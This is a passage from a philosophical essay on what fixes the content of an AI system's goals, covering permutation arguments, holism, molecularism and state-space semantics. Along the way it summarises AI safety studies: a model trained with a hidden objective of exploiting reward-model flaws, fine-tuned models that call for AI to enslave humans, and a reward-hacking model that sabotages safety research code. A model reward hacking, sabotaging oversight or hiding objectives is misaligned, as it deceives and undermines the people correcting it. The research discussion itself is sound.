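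Success conditions of this kind aren't narrow. Whether an action succeeds depends on its effects, and the same action can have different effects in the worlds of two duplicates. Opening a valve brings H2O at one reservoir site and XYZ at the other, so different liquids lead to the same changes to the weights. The thesis *Success Semantics* accordingly describes Whyte's theory as an account of broad content.

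One later version begins with inclinations toward the agent's own internal states, such as the experience of tasting cherries. Duplicates might share the contents of these inclinations but not the contents of the beliefs that serve them. If someone removed your brain and connected it to a computer simulation, features of the program would come to determine whether those beliefs were true. The closest equivalent for the reservoir agent would be the goal of receiving a "full" reading. Both agents could share that goal, but a gauge stuck on "full" would satisfy it regardless of the reservoir's level.

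A further difficulty is that people and machines often act on beliefs they are unsure of. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the example of Ida, who is only half confident of something and takes a free bet that pays $500 if it is false. Her action succeeds if what she half believes is false. Many AI systems choose by weighing probabilities in this way.

### Swapping full and empty

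A standard model of such choices says that an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. If P(s | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome s when it takes action a, and u(s) is how much it values that outcome, then

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) u(s).

Suppose the reservoir agent can open or close its valve, and the tank will end up either full or empty. The table gives two interpretations of the agent, and the second swaps "full" and "empty" throughout.

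| | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of full after opening | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of empty after opening | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of full after closing | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of empty after closing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of full | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of empty | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility of opening | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of closing | 0.2 | 0.2 |

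On the ordinary interpretation, the agent wants a full tank and thinks that opening the valve will probably fill it. On the swapped interpretation, it wants an empty tank and thinks that opening the valve will probably empty it. In either case it opens the valve, and prefers doing so by the same margin. The two columns describe the same internal states.

The result holds for any number of outcomes. Let π be a permutation, a rule that exchanges outcomes with one another so that each outcome is used exactly once. Define new probabilities and utilities by

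P_π(π(s) | a) = P(s | a) and u_π(π(s)) = u(s).

Every product in the original sum appears in the new one, attached to a different outcome, so the total is the same:

EU_π(a) = Σ_s P_π(π(s) | a) u_π(π(s)) = Σ_s P(s | a) u(s) = EU(a).

Ten outcomes can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways, and every arrangement predicts the same choices. Learning alone doesn't settle which arrangement is correct, because an interpreter can also permute what the agent takes each piece of evidence to show. A goal's role in decision making therefore explains why it is a goal but doesn't determine its content.

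Lewis recognized this problem in 1983, when he pointed out that an interpreter can distort an agent's beliefs and desires together so that the distortions cancel out and the interpretation still fits the agent's behavior. He replied that a correct interpretation must also represent the agent as reasonable, and that some contents are more natural than others and so better candidates for what anyone thinks or wants.

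Naturalness excludes many bizarre interpretations, but a full tank and an empty tank seem equally natural. Requiring reasonable desires is also risky for AI systems, because an interpreter who assumed that the CoinRun agent wanted something sensible would have concluded that it wanted the coin. Requiring reasonable beliefs is safer. An agent that has repeatedly opened its valve and registered the result should believe that opening the valve does what it actually does. But this requirement depends on what the agent perceives.

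### What sensors and valves can rule out

The obvious objection to the swap is that when the tank is full, the agent's gauge sends a signal that makes the agent treat one outcome as having occurred, and it would be perverse to say that this outcome is an empty tank. A second objection is that opening the valve really does fill the tank. On the swapped interpretation, the agent would be wrong about both its tank and its own actions nearly all the time.

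This is a good reason to reject the swapped interpretation of the agent as it is now installed, but it depends on how the agent is connected to its tank. Suppose an engineer puts an exact copy of the network at another site and mounts the gauge upside down, so that it signals "full" when the tank is empty. She also connects the "open" command to a drain. When this tank is full, the copy receives the "empty" signal and sends the "open" command. The tank drains, the signal changes to "full", and the copy stops. The two networks can have the same weights, receive the same signals and send the same commands, even though one keeps its town's tank full and the other keeps its tank empty.

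The two networks can't share the content that the tank is full. The theorist could reply that the gauge and the drain are parts of the agent, so the two agents aren't duplicates. That boundary is reasonable, and it blocks this swap.

A goal's role in motivation and practical inference does not rule out other swaps. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the tank being full of H2O if it opens the valve and a probability of 0 to it being full of XYZ, and that it gives the first outcome a utility of 1 and all others 0. If an interpreter exchanges the two liquids, the agent wants XYZ and expects XYZ, and the expected utility of opening the valve is still 0.9. The exchange also preserves every connection with perception and action, because the liquids have the same effects on the sensors. An interpreter could likewise exchange a full tank with an empty one whose gauge is stuck at "full",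 unless the agent has some other way to check.

Links to sensors and valves can therefore rule out swapping outcomes that affect the agent differently. When outcomes affect it in the same way, something outside the agent would have to determine which one it aims at, if anything does.

A real network illustrates this for states that are more like beliefs than goals. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein report that classifiers trained on the network's internal activity classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. Chalmers adds that when the researchers changed the activity for one square from that for a black tile to that for a white tile, the network produced moves that suited the altered board. So the activity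 affected the network's moves as well as correlating with the board.

But the lists of moves don't mention colors. If a community on another planet played with black and white swapped, its games would produce the same lists and so the same network. The network's role supports something like "a tile belonging to the player who moved first". The researchers could call that tile black because they knew which color moves first on Earth.

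Chalmers considers the information a state carries as well as its use, but that may not settle the color either. If the information consists of correlations in the training data, it may be the same in both communities.

### Evidence that current systems have goal states

Even if a goal's role doesn't determine its content, researchers can ask whether current systems have states with that role. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive.

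Some of the evidence comes from economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. In experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024), a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to make higher offers as proposer if it had already been the responder. The GPT-4 version's offers didn't change, but it asked for a smaller share as responder after it had been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take such behavior to suggest that language models can use game theory to deal with other agents. The behavior is rather weak evidence of a goal's role, because a shift in offers doesn't show that a system is choosing means to an outcome. It is even weaker evidence of the goal's content, since a system that cared about money, fairness or imitating people might shift its offers in the same way.

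Coding agents are better evidence of the role. They divide an objective into smaller tasks, write code across several files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. This is close to what the functional theory requires, because the agents change their means while pursuing the same outcome.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: users supply these agents' objectives, each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that change with the prompt. The first two seem less serious for goal states than for desires. An employee who takes a task from her manager still has the goal of completing it, and a goal that lasts only an hour can still steer a system during that time. In Chalmers's terms, a goal from a user's prompt would be an active attitude, present in the network's activations during a session, whereas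 a lasting goal would be dispositional and would have to be in its weights.

Goldstein and Levinstein think a separate problem, instability, is potentially the most serious. A small change in wording can make a language model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They suggest two replies. The first is that each session may be a separate agent, so a session playing chess can have the goal of winning without having any goal about the poetry another session is writing. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behavior.

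Both replies are consistent with the same record of behavior, so evidence of a goal's role can fail to determine its content. In most chess games, the user wants the system to play to win, so the goal of winning and the goal of doing what the user wants lead to the same play. To distinguish them, researchers would need cases where the two goals conflict, such as a game in which the user has made it clear that he would enjoy winning for once.

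In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for stable preferences more directly. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes from a set of several hundred written descriptions, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The utilities fitted the larger models' choices better, and these models also tended to value a gamble at roughly the expected utility of its possible results.

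Critics have objected that a forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none, and that the answers depend on how researchers ask the questions. The answers may also have little to do with what a model does when carrying out a task. If the results hold up, they support a claim about role, namely that something in these models orders outcomes consistently. They don't on their own support a claim about content, because permuting the outcomes would leave the fit unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues could say what the models prefer only by reading the descriptions as ordinary English. That reading is sensible, but it is based on how the models use words generally, not on the coherence of their choices.

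An experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) bears more directly on content. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores responses. Marks and colleagues first trained a model on documents that described supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited other flaws that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

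That last result helps to distinguish a goal from a set of habits. If the model had acquired only habits, it should have kept to the flaws it had practiced. Instead it extended the behavior to new flaws, which fits a goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly, combined with beliefs from the documents about what that is. But the documents also described AI systems that behave this way, so the model might have been imitating those systems, whether or not high ratings would follow. A test would be to give the model new documents saying that reward models no longer prefer chocolate but AI systems still add it.

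Marks and colleagues then asked four teams, who didn't know about the training, to investigate the model. Three discovered the hidden objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the network's internal activity. The fourth team failed; it could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data. The experiment shows that auditors can sometimes identify a goal deliberately trained into a system, but the successful teams had evidence about the system's history as well as its internal workings.

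Researchers have better methods for editing something like a belief than for editing a goal. In one experiment Chalmers describes, they altered a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower, so the edit hadn't produced a fully general belief. A comparable test for the hospital assistant would change the state that seems to be its goal, leave its information about patients alone, and check whether it then chose different means in many cases.

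## Holism and the inferences that a goal concept cannot lose

When researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they also changed the role of "Rome" in its reasoning. If a representation's content is its conceptual role, did the model still have the same concept of Rome? The same question arises for goals, because nearly everything a system learns changes some of its inferences. An evaluator needs to know which of those changes give the system a different goal.

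### From some inferences to all of them

Holism is the view that all of a representation's inferential connections help to fix its content. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out the usual argument for it:

1. An expression's inferential relations at least partly constitute its meaning.
2. No principled distinction separates the inferential relations that constitute its meaning from the others.
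3. So all of its inferential relations constitute its meaning.

Fodor and Lepore are not holists. They find the consequences of holism outlandish and think that conceptual role semantics has great difficulty avoiding them. (Fodor preferred his causal theory of content.)

The first premise is the basic claim of conceptual role semantics. Examples give the second its appeal. Someone who has the concept of a dog presumably must be ready to infer that a dog is an animal. It is less clear whether she must also be ready to infer that dogs bark, that they descend from wolves, or that some people are allergic to them, and there is no obvious rule for deciding which inferences the concept requires.

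If every connection counts towards a concept's content, a change to one concept can change many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the example of "squirrel", which is connected to "animal", then to "koala" and then to "Australia". Suppose the hospital assistant learns that the pharmacy now closes at six. "Pharmacy" is connected to "drug", "drug" to "sedation", and "sedation" to "consent". On a strict holist view, the assistant's concept of consent has therefore changed, so it no longer has the goal it had that morning, and all its other goals have changed too.

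Holism also seems to make it impossible to change one's mind. If I stop believing that dogs make good pets, I now mean something else by "dog", so there is no single claim that I used to accept and now reject. Even drawing a new conclusion becomes a problem, because its words no longer mean what they meant in the premises. On this view, Bostrom's machine with the sealed envelope could not learn anything about the values inside without changing its goal.

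According to Jones and colleagues, critics of commonsense psychology have argued mainly from holism and from considerations like those Twin Earth raises. Holism threatens the generalization that thirsty people who believe there is water in front of them will usually drink it, because if no two people share that belief, the generalization applies to nobody.

The argument has two weak points. First, as Fodor and Lepore themselves notice, it is a slippery slope. There may be no principled difference between the hours that count as evening and those that don't, but it doesn't follow that every hour is evening. Second, as the encyclopedia points out, even if all of a concept's connections help to determine its content, a change in one connection needn't change the content. In the same way, a student's grade depends on every answer in the exam, but one more correct answer may not change the grade.

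Fodor and Lepore also argue against identifying meanings with whole roles on the grounds that roles don't combine the way meanings do. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow". But suppose someone thinks that cows and brown things are generally harmless, although the few brown cows are nearly all fierce. She will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", and nothing in the role of either word seems to account for that inference.

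Block replied that the role of "cow" can include the inference "dangerous if brown", and that leaving it out assumes that holism is false. His reply seems correct, but it would make a concept very hard to test. The assistant might handle consent well in ordinary cases, and sedated patients well in other respects, yet accept a sedated patient's mumbled agreement. A holist would count this error as a fact about the assistant's concept of consent, so an evaluator couldn't fully know the concept without testing it in every combination with other concepts.

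### Molecularism

Molecularism denies the second premise, holding that only some of a representation's connections fix its content. A constitutive inference for a concept is one that a thinker must be disposed to make in order to have that concept. The meaning of "kill", for instance, might depend on "cause" and "die" but not on anything the speaker believes about murderers.

Michael Dummett defended molecularism, the view that understanding a word requires mastery of only a limited part of the language, by considering how people learn languages. He argued that if each word's meaning depended on every other word, a child couldn't understand any part of English before mastering all of it. A medical student can learn what consent is once she understands words such as "agree" and "know", before she has learned any anesthesiology. Dummett's argument is less persuasive for a language model, because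 it is trained on every kind of text together and doesn't have to understand one part of the language before training on the rest.

Christopher Peacocke held that to have some concepts, a person must find certain inferences primitively compelling, which means that she accepts them without having to derive them from anything else. For the concept of conjunction, one such inference is the step from "P and Q" to "P". Nobody knows whether a language model finds anything compelling, but we can test whether its inferences depend on particular documents. If the assistant gives up an inference when someone removes a document from its records, the inference depended on that document. An inference that it keeps whatever the documents say is a better candidate for being constitutive of the concept.

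Devitt (2010), in *A Case for Semantic Localism*, a chapter from a 1996 book, rejects the demand for a special principle. He argues that we attribute meanings to explain people's behavior and to use what they think as a guide to the world, and that only some of a concept's inferential properties matter for these purposes. This suits an evaluator, who also has definite purposes, but the hospital's lawyers and its scheduling staff might attribute content to the assistant for different reasons and pick out different inferences. Devitt can reply that our purposes only determine which of the assistant's properties interest us, and that it has those properties either way.

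### Two changes to the concept of consent

Suppose the hospital has corrected the assistant's mistake about admission forms, and that its concept of consent now involves three dispositions:

1. If a patient doesn't know what she is agreeing to, it infers that she hasn't consented.
2. If she agrees because someone threatens her, it infers that she hasn't consented.
3. If she signed a consent form for the procedure within the past year, it infers that the form is still valid.

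First the hospital shortens the period for which its forms are valid to six months, and the assistant changes the third disposition to match. It now stops when it finds a form that is eight months old.

A holist would say that the role of "consent" has changed, so the assistant has a new goal. A molecularist who counts only the first two dispositions as constitutive would say that the assistant has kept its goal and acquired a new belief about forms. Nearly everyone at the hospital would agree with the molecularist.

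Then a later round of training goes wrong, and the assistant loses the second disposition. A patient's son threatens to put her in a home unless she agrees to an operation. A nurse records the threat, the patient signs, and the assistant books the operation.

The holist again says that the assistant has a new goal, but he said the same when the forms changed, so the hospital can't use his verdict as a warning. The molecularist says that the assistant has replaced its original goal with another that it also expresses with the word "consent". An evaluator couldn't have made this useful distinction by counting changed decisions. The harmless change probably affected many more bookings, because expired forms are common and recorded threats are rare.

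But another molecularist might put only the first disposition on the list and say that the assistant still aims at consent and has acquired a terrible belief about it. Both molecularists predict the same bookings, but they may disagree about the remedy, since an explanation might correct a false belief and yet make no difference to a system with a different goal.

The second disposition raises a further difficulty because it uses the concept of a threat. A surgeon who tells a patient that she will die without the operation is warning her, not threatening her. If the assistant started to treat such warnings as threats, it would reject many valid consents without changing its rule that threats invalidate consent. The molecularist must therefore decide whether the constitutive inferences of "threat" are also constitutive of "consent". If a concept always inherits the constitutive inferences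 of the concepts it uses, the molecularist's list may grow until it is hard to distinguish from the holist's.

### Quine's challenge

Philosophers call a sentence analytic if its meaning is enough to make it true, as seems to be so for "All pediatricians are doctors". The truth of a synthetic sentence, such as "All pediatricians are rich", also depends on what the world is like. If this distinction is sound, a molecularist could say that the constitutive inferences are the analytic ones. In the 1950s, W. V. Quine persuaded many philosophers that the distinction is unsound.

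Quine found that each definition of "analytic" he considered depended on an idea that needed explaining just as much. For example, on one definition, a sentence is analytic if we can turn it into a truth of logic by replacing words with synonyms, but explaining what makes two words synonyms seems to require the notion of analyticity again. He also asked what explanatory difference there is between an analytic sentence and one that people believe very firmly.

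Quine thought some sentences seem analytic because they are central to our system of beliefs, so we would give them up last. He could cite science as evidence, since experiments test large bodies of theory together and researchers can revise almost any part. Even if Newton had introduced "force equals mass times acceleration" as a definition, later physicists would have judged it by how well the whole theory did.

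The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* finds centrality a poor explanation of why some sentences seem analytic. "There have been black dogs" is about as secure as a belief can be, but nobody thinks that its meaning makes it true. "A fortnight is two weeks" seems analytic but isn't central to our beliefs. The entry still takes Quine's challenge seriously, and illustrates it with a 2001 Ontario court case about whether the law could restrict marriage to heterosexual couples. Both sides obtained affidavits from philosophers. One philosopher testified that heterosexuality was part of the meaning of "marriage" and another that it wasn't. Learning that some people found the inference from marriage to heterosexuality compelling would not have helped the court.

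Experts could easily disagree in the same way about consent and threats. A firm conviction that coerced agreement isn't consent may reflect the meaning of "consent" or only a moral view that nearly everyone shares.

Fodor and Lepore use Quine's conclusion to argue against conceptual role semantics. Roles in analytic inferences do combine in the way that meanings do, so a theorist could identify meaning with those roles. But if Quine is right, there are no analytic inferences, and the theorist has nothing left to identify meaning with. Fodor and Lepore add that the argument for holism fails whether or not the analytic-synthetic distinction is sound. If it is sound, the argument's second premise is false, and if it is unsound, the first premise is false because meanings must combine.

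### Boghossian's defense

Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, answers that anyone who believes in definite facts about meaning has to accept some analytic inferences. If "lawyer" and "attorney" mean the same thing, the inference from "she is a lawyer" to "she is an attorney" holds because of what the words mean. Fodor and Lepore believe in definite facts about meaning, so they can't consistently deny that there are such inferences.

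His more important point is that a constitutive inference doesn't have to be analytic, or even valid. Suppose nobody could mean what we mean by "rattling" without being ready to infer that a rattling thing is dangerous. Then everyone who has the concept would treat the inference as a good one, but rattling things could still be harmless.

Fodor and Lepore reply that Quine had really shown that no inference is such that accepting it is constitutive of meaning. Boghossian answers that this begs the question, since conceptual role semantics is the view that some inferences are like this. He concedes that nobody has come close to saying which ones.

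Distinguishing constitutive inferences from valid ones is useful when studying machines, because we can't assume that we would endorse the inferences that constitute a machine's concepts. Before the hospital corrected it, the assistant inferred consent from an admission form. If that inference was constitutive of its concept of consent, the assistant never had the hospital's concept, and the correction gave it a new goal instead of informing it about the old one.

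*Holophobia*, a reply to Fodor, proposes that the molecularist needs only a distinction between what a cognitive system treats as if it were analytic and what it doesn't. Without settling any dispute about meaning, an evaluator can ask which inferences the assistant will keep when instructions, evidence or further training count against them.

### Explanatorily basic dispositions

But Quine could say that resistance to change only shows how firmly a system holds a belief. Paul Horwich answers that a word gets its meaning from the use that explains all its other uses. People call blood, roses and stop signs "red" because they are disposed to apply the word to things that look a certain way in good light. Those uses don't explain the disposition, since someone who had never seen a stop sign could have the same one. Devitt has made a similar proposal.

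Explaining how a use of a word began isn't enough to show that the word's present meaning depends on it. "Lobbying" got its name from the lobbies where people waited to speak to politicians, but it would keep its present meaning even if "lobby" stopped applying to parts of buildings. Likewise, an assistant might have first learned about consent from examples of signed forms but no longer rely on signatures. The entry on the analytic-synthetic distinction suggests combining Horwich's idea with one of Fodor's, so that the other uses must also still depend on the basic use, without it depending on them.

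The proposal may not work for highly theoretical words. Physicists acquire concepts such as *space* and *positron* along with a cluster of related claims, any of which may change as the theory improves. Perhaps, then, no small set of uses explains the rest of such a word's uses. Consent might be somewhat similar, because it is connected to the concepts of knowledge, pressure, competence and the right to withdraw. We also have no reason to expect people to know by reflection which of their own uses are basic.

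### Looking for constitutive inferences in a network

People's dispositions are hard to remove one at a time, but engineers can at least try this with a network. Let pⱼ be the probability that the assistant makes inference j in suitable test cases, and let pⱼ(without i) be the same probability after an engineer has removed disposition i. The effect of i on j is then

E(i → j) = pⱼ − pⱼ(without i).

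If E(i → j) is large and E(j → i) is small, then j depends on i but not vice versa, as Horwich's proposal requires.

Suppose i is the general disposition about threats, and j is a more specific one about patients whose relatives threaten to abandon them. Removing i might reduce the probability of the specific inference from 0.95 to 0.20, while removing j might reduce the probability of the general inference only from 0.96 to 0.93. This would be some evidence that the general disposition is the basic one. If the engineer removed the rule about how long a form lasts, she would expect very little else to change.

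Quine's worry returns here. If she removed the assistant's disposition to trust hospital records, nearly all its decisions about consent would change, but trust in records isn't part of what consent is. She could deal with this example by testing the assistant on stories without records. More generally, she could look for inferences that matter wherever the concept occurs and matter much less elsewhere. This would still be a matter of degree, so she would have to choose the point at which an inference counts as constitutive.

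Removing a single disposition is also difficult. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen and colleagues (2023) used about 5,000 factual edits to test whether models also updated the facts that followed from each edit. For instance, a model edited to say that Jack is Johnny's son should revise what it says about Jack's siblings. The usual editing methods often failed to produce these changes.

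This result does not count against holism, even though so little spread from one belief to another, because holism does not predict how many other dispositions will change. For the holist, an edit that altered exactly one inference would still change the concept's total role and therefore its content. The result does complicate the engineer's test, because an edit may remove a general inference and leave a specific one in place simply because the edit was shallow.

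### What further training changes

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on a smaller set of examples, can have much wider effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did.

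In one control that is especially relevant to conceptual role, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. Since both models learned to write the same code, the difference must have come from what the requests implied about the assistant's reasons for writing it.

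Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) soon reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* with different data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and coherent answers more than 99% of the time. The effect also appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters.

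*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a similar result in reinforcement learning. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that such cheating was acceptable reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90%, although the model went on cheating.

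In these results, a change to one disposition altered many others that had no obvious connection with it. This would support holism only if the models' concepts had also changed, which the results don't show. To find out whether GPT-4o's concept of harm had changed, researchers would need to know whether it still drew the same conclusions about what is harmful. Some evidence suggests that it would have. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues report that models fine-tuned to write insecure code described their own code as insecure, which suggests that they could still apply the concept of security while acting against it.

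A system can therefore lose a goal while keeping the concept. If the hospital assistant passed every test of its three dispositions about consent but no longer halted when consent was missing, its constitutive inferences would be unchanged. The state that once steered its bookings would have stopped doing so, and someone who tested only the assistant's inferences would miss the change.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) also compared the internal features of models before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's activity into many features, each active only occasionally. One of the features whose activity had increased most in misaligned versions of GPT-4o was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original model give misaligned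 answers, and reducing it in a misaligned model improved the answers. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behavior.

This suggests that fine-tuning mostly changed how much the model used a feature it already had. But Wang and colleagues described the fine-tuned models with features they had learned from the original one, so they might have missed a new concept.

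Methods that learn features from both models together have the opposite weakness. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that many features seemed to exist only in a chat model because of an artifact of the method, when they were also present in the model it was fine-tuned from.

A study of a single ability gives clearer evidence of continuity. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) told language models which objects were in which boxes and asked what a particular box contained. They identified the parts of Meta's Llama-7B that tracked the answer. Mostly the same parts performed the task in versions fine-tuned for other purposes, including one trained on arithmetic, and in the versions that did better, fine-tuning had improved an existing mechanism. A molecularist would expect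 this sort of stability in the mechanism behind a concept, even when the concept's uses vary. But tracking the contents of boxes is much simpler than applying the concept of consent, and a mechanism can stay in place while the rest of the network uses its results differently.

### When the world model is replaced

In all these cases the model kept most of its original concepts. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered a more drastic change. An agent may define its goal in terms of the states in its model of the world. If it replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain those states, and the goal would then be undefined. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, since an agent's ontology is its account of what kinds of things there are.

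He suggested translating the goal by comparing how the two models behave. Each model has a finite set of states and gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. The agent looks for a mapping between the models that makes their behavior match as closely as possible. If M(s | s′) is the probability with which the mapping assigns new state s′ to old state s, and U₀(s) is the old utility of s, the utility of the new state is

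U₁(s′) = Σ_s M(s | s′) U₀(s).

Suppose the reservoir agent's old model has the states "full" and "empty", with utilities of 1 and 0. A better model has separate states for a tank full of H2O and a tank full of XYZ. If both behave just as "full" did when valves open and close, the mapping assigns both to "full" and each gets a utility of 1. A state that corresponds to "full" with probability 0.7 and to "empty" with probability 0.3 gets a utility of 0.7. The town might have wanted only H2O, but the agent could not have learned that from the old model.

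An agent could also use constitutive inferences to carry a goal over to a new model. It would look for whatever in the new model satisfies the same inferences, rather than for new states that behave like the old ones. For the hospital assistant, that would be some relation between a patient and a procedure that doesn't hold when the patient doesn't know what she is agreeing to or when someone has threatened her.

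This would work well if the new model still represented knowledge and threats. If it described patients only in terms of brain activity, the assistant would first have to translate those concepts using their own constitutive inferences, and the same problem could recur. Eventually the translation would need concepts that both models share, perhaps ones connected directly to the assistant's records and bookings.

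The new model might also contain more than one thing that satisfies the inferences. Suppose the assistant's old model gave each patient a single, fixed wish about each procedure, while the new one represents wishes that change from hour to hour. A patient freely signs a form on Monday, knowing what the operation involves, but on Wednesday she is delirious and refuses it. Her agreement on Monday satisfies both constitutive inferences. Agreement that lasts until the operation begins might also satisfy them, but it would lead to different bookings. The assistant's old goal doesn't determine which kind of agreement it should now pursue.

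De Blanc thought it would help to study how people reinterpret their values when their own picture of the world changes. The definition of death is a well-documented case. For most of history, anyone whose heart had permanently stopped would also never regain consciousness, and doctors could infer death from either. Ventilators then made it possible to keep a heart beating after the brain had irreversibly stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that patients in this condition were dead, and some doctors and philosophers still disagree. An AI assistant with the goal of removing vital organs only from the dead would also have had to decide whether these patients counted as dead, and its existing inferences would have supported both answers.

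## Measuring whether two systems have similar concepts

If every inference helps to fix a concept's content, the nurse and the hospital assistant can't have the same concept of consent, because they are bound to disagree about something connected with it. Many philosophers think this matters less than it seems, since explaining and comparing thoughts may require only that concepts be similar. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) attribute this suggestion to Harman, Block and Stich, among others.

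The suggestion is attractive to an evaluator because she would no longer have to decide which inferences a system must make to have the concept of consent, only how close the assistant's concept is to the nurse's. This closeness also seems measurable in neural networks, since engineers can record their activity as lists of numbers and calculate how far apart the lists are.

### Churchland's state spaces

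Churchland (2009), in *Neurosemantics*, describes the problem as finding a criterion for mapping one person's concepts onto another's in a way that preserves their meaning. His own answer, which he proposed in the 1980s, is that a concept's content depends on its position in a space with one dimension for each neuron's activity, and that concepts are similar in meaning when they are close together in that space. For example, the activity of three neurons at any moment is a point with three coordinates.

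One of his diagrams shows a space of faces with three dimensions, such as the width of the nose, though he thought the space people really use has at least twenty. The dimensions in this diagram are features of faces, whereas in others they are neurons, and this difference later became important.

Fodor and Lepore named the view "state-space semantics" and attacked it in 1992. They pointed out that distance is measured between points in the same space, so to compare your concept with mine, we first have to know that our spaces have the same dimensions. If one of my dimensions is the width of a nose and one of yours is the weight of the face's owner, two faces could have the same coordinates in our two spaces without looking alike. But to decide whether two dimensions represent the same thing, we need a notion of sameness of meaning, which similarity was supposed to make unnecessary.

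In their example, you think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space therefore has a dimension that mine lacks, and the theory doesn't determine how much this reduces the similarity of our concepts of Nebraska. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* attributes this "collateral information problem" to people's different histories with the same concept.

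Fodor and Lepore also ask what gives the dimensions their own content. Churchland came to hold that causal connections with the world do, such as the one between red things and a dimension for redness. Fodor and Lepore reply that if so, such connections could presumably also give the concept of a dog its content, and the concept's position in the space would then be irrelevant.

### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

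Suppose two maps show the same towns, but one is upside down and drawn to a different scale. The towns' coordinates don't match, yet towns that are far apart on one map are far apart on the other. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) applied this idea to neural networks by comparing the distances between points in one network with the corresponding distances in another. This method doesn't require knowing what either network's dimensions mean, and it works even if the networks have different numbers of dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller version in 2000.

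Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different sense organs, they presented the same samples in four codes. One code gave the light measured at each of twelve wavelengths as a decimal, a second gave it as binary digits, and a third spread each measurement over five inputs. The fourth gave only each sample's serial number. They trained five networks on each code, starting from different random weights. Every network had three hidden units, which lie between the input and the output.

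When two networks were trained on the same code, their distances had a correlation above 0.87. When the codes differed, the correlation was above 0.8 for the first three codes and somewhat lower if one of the networks had learned from serial numbers. A second experiment used networks with one to ten hidden units. Those with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, but the rest had an average correlation of about 0.93 with other networks trained on the same code.

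Laakso and Cottrell conclude that individuals with different senses and different numbers of neurons can represent the world in similar ways. Their evidence is good for different numbers of neurons but weaker for different senses, because most of the input codes were similar before any training. The decimal code and the spread-out code already had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the serial numbers were very different from the others. In the second experiment, networks trained on serial numbers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks trained on the decimal code. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which may be right, but they didn't test it.

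Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's method a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. The method's dimensions are neurons, so it might show that two networks are in similar physical states. Showing that these states have similar content would take a further argument, which Churchland hadn't supplied.

To show why the argument is needed, they imagine a group of neurons whose activity causes an animal to flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain and keep all their connections with each other, the same activity may no longer cause flight, or have any function at all, because its function depends on what else the group is connected to. The distances between the group's patterns of activity would stay the same.

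Fodor and Lepore's example about rocks is less persuasive. They imagine two people who agree that rocks are hard and heavy, but one also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that the two people's concepts of a rock are similar. A measure based on all the distances could reflect this disagreement, because a dimension for animacy would place rocks closer to animals for the person who thinks they are animate. The measure still wouldn't determine how much two people can disagree before their concepts no longer count as similar.

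### Two standard measures

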